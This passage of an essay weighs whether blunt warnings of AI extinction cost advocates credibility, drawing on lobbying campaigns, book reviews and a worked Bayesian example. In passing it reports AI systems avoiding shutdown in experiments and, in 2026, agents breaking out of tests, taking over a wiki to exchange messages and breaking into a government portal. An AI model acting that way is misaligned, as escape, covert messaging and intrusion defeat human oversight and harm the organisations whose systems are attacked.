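About a hundred parliamentarians later put their names to ControlAI's campaign, which is stronger evidence than private praise. Still, they are fewer than one in ten members of the two houses at Westminster, and the group met only people who were willing to meet it. ControlAI is also reporting on its own success. It did not give half of the parliamentarians a milder briefing for comparison, so nobody knows how many would have signed after hearing only about cyberattacks.

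What the legislators signed was also less drastic than what they had heard. A politician can support binding rules on AI without expecting extinction. Combining a frightening diagnosis with a moderate request is close to what Mowshowitz wanted for SB 1047. It makes blunt talk easier for listeners to act on, because they don't have to defend every word.

People who have tried blunt talk in Washington remember 2023 differently. Soares began meeting congressional staff that summer and was so encouraged that he suggested writing the book. Harris (2025), a co-founder of Gladstone AI, agreed that honesty no longer makes advocates less effective, but said that it did in 2023. His company was then writing a report for the US State Department, and he met a great deal of resistance to printing words like "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

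Both could be right. Staff can listen to anything in a private meeting, but a report commissioned by a government department may embarrass the department. Deutsch and Gerard drew a similar distinction between private and public responses. For an adviser, this suggests saying the frightening part in person before trying to get it into a document that someone else has to approve.

### How researchers and reviewers took the book

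*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times best-seller. The Guardian's reviewer took its argument seriously, while Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, found the book tiresome. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also worry about AI catastrophe. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, complained that the book left important steps in its argument undefended. The philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks AI could well be catastrophic, found its case for near-certain extinction unconvincing.

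Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's theory can't be tested before the disaster it predicts. Matthew Barnett also checked Yudkowsky's claims about the Bank of Japan. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in rejecting the argument, just as Soares has in promoting it, but the objection is reasonable.

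These reviewers mostly objected to the certainty and quality of the argument. Few treated the subject as beneath discussion, which is the reaction people fear when they avoid the word "extinction". But reviews are a poor measure of what a field thinks. AI Impacts ran its latest survey nine months before the book appeared, so it can't show whether the book changed anyone's mind. The most direct evidence about researchers is that most people in AI whom Soares approached declined to comment. They may have disliked the book, or wanted to avoid a dispute involving their employers.

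Researchers may be the hardest audience for the book, because most already have much lower estimates of the risk and may discount someone whose claim is so far from their own. A retired diplomat who has no estimate to compare the claim with has to judge the speaker partly by confidence and credentials. If that is right, the certainty that persuades officials could put off the specialists they later ask for advice.

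Researchers also take blunt talk about AI personally. In the comments under Soares's essay, one reader urged campaigners to stigmatise people who work at AI companies, and another brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps. A researcher who works on alignment at OpenAI replied that he took the risk very seriously and had ordered the book, but objected to comparisons with Nazis. Soares hadn't called for any of this, but the exchange shows how easily harsh judgement of a company's actions becomes judgement of its employees, who are colleagues of the researcher speaking out.

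### Advocacy or events?

Shlegeris thought opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI systems had improved. Soares agreed that this was part of the reason, but thought it mattered less than Shlegeris implied. He pointed out that the dinner took place in late 2024, before the release of the Chinese company DeepSeek's best-known model made AI a much bigger subject in Congress. He also thought that experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided being shut down had persuaded as many people as improved capabilities had, and that legislators often learned of those experiments from blunt advocates.

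The events of 2026 make it much harder to tell whether blunt talk costs advocates credibility. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that the company leaders' calls for a slower pace came soon after several AI systems had broken out of closed tests. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki to exchange messages and broken into an Australian government health portal. Anyone who had been warning about AI, bluntly or mildly, would have found a more attentive audience that September.

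To tell whether blunt talk about extinction has started to work, we need to compare it with a message that doesn't mention extinction over the same period. Suppose an advocate who talks about extinction briefed 40 legislators in February 2026 and won over 8, then briefed another 40 in August and won over 20. Suppose also that a colleague who talked only about cyberattacks went from 10 to 22 over the same months. Both gained 12, so we should attribute the increase to something that changed between February and August, not to the first advocate's bluntness.

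Events can hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. The book came out a few weeks after the disappointment over GPT-5. The same argument might have had a much better reception in August 2026.

Advocacy and events are also not entirely separate causes. A legislator who had heard in 2025 that AI agents might escape their developers' control would have understood the significance of the news in July 2026, while one who had heard only about deepfakes might have seen it as a computer security problem. In that case, neither the briefing nor the incident alone would have changed the first legislator's mind. To measure this, a group like ControlAI could randomly choose which legislators hear about extinction first and which hear about cyberattacks first. Because both groups would see the same news, it could then compare what they do after the next incident.

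### If the prediction fails

Most of this evidence covers a year or two, and a blunt forecast may do its damage later. Imagine a listener who thinks an adviser's estimate is as likely to be right as the view that the risk is practically zero. The adviser says there is a 70 per cent chance of extinction within three years. Three years pass and everyone is alive. If the adviser's estimate was right, there was only a 30 per cent chance of this, so the listener's trust in it should fall from 50 per cent to

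0.3/(0.3 + 1) ≈ 23 per cent.

If the adviser had said 20 per cent instead, it would fall only to 44. A listener who ignores the probability and remembers only the prediction of doom may judge the adviser more harshly in both cases.

An adviser who loses credibility by warning of AI catastrophe can't regain it by being right, because if everyone dies, nobody will be left to give her credit. A warning that prevents disaster may also go uncredited. Programmers spent the late 1990s fixing software that couldn't handle the year 2000, and when very little went wrong, many people concluded that the fuss had been pointless.

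Leaving the date out of a forecast spares advocates embarrassment if the date passes and the forecast hasn't come true, but it invites the complaint that the forecast can't be tested. Putting the date in a title is riskier. If 2028 begins uneventfully, critics will be able to mock the scenario *AI 2027*, even though some of its authors thought a later year more likely.

Advocates can partly protect their credibility by also predicting things that would happen before a catastrophe. Someone who predicted in 2024 that, within three years, AI agents would break out of a test and attack another company has since gained a good deal of credibility. They would have lost some by now if nothing like that had happened. The researcher's one-in-five estimate has no date. If she means one in five over the next thirty years, she should say so, because otherwise a colleague may decide in 2030 that she was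 wrong.
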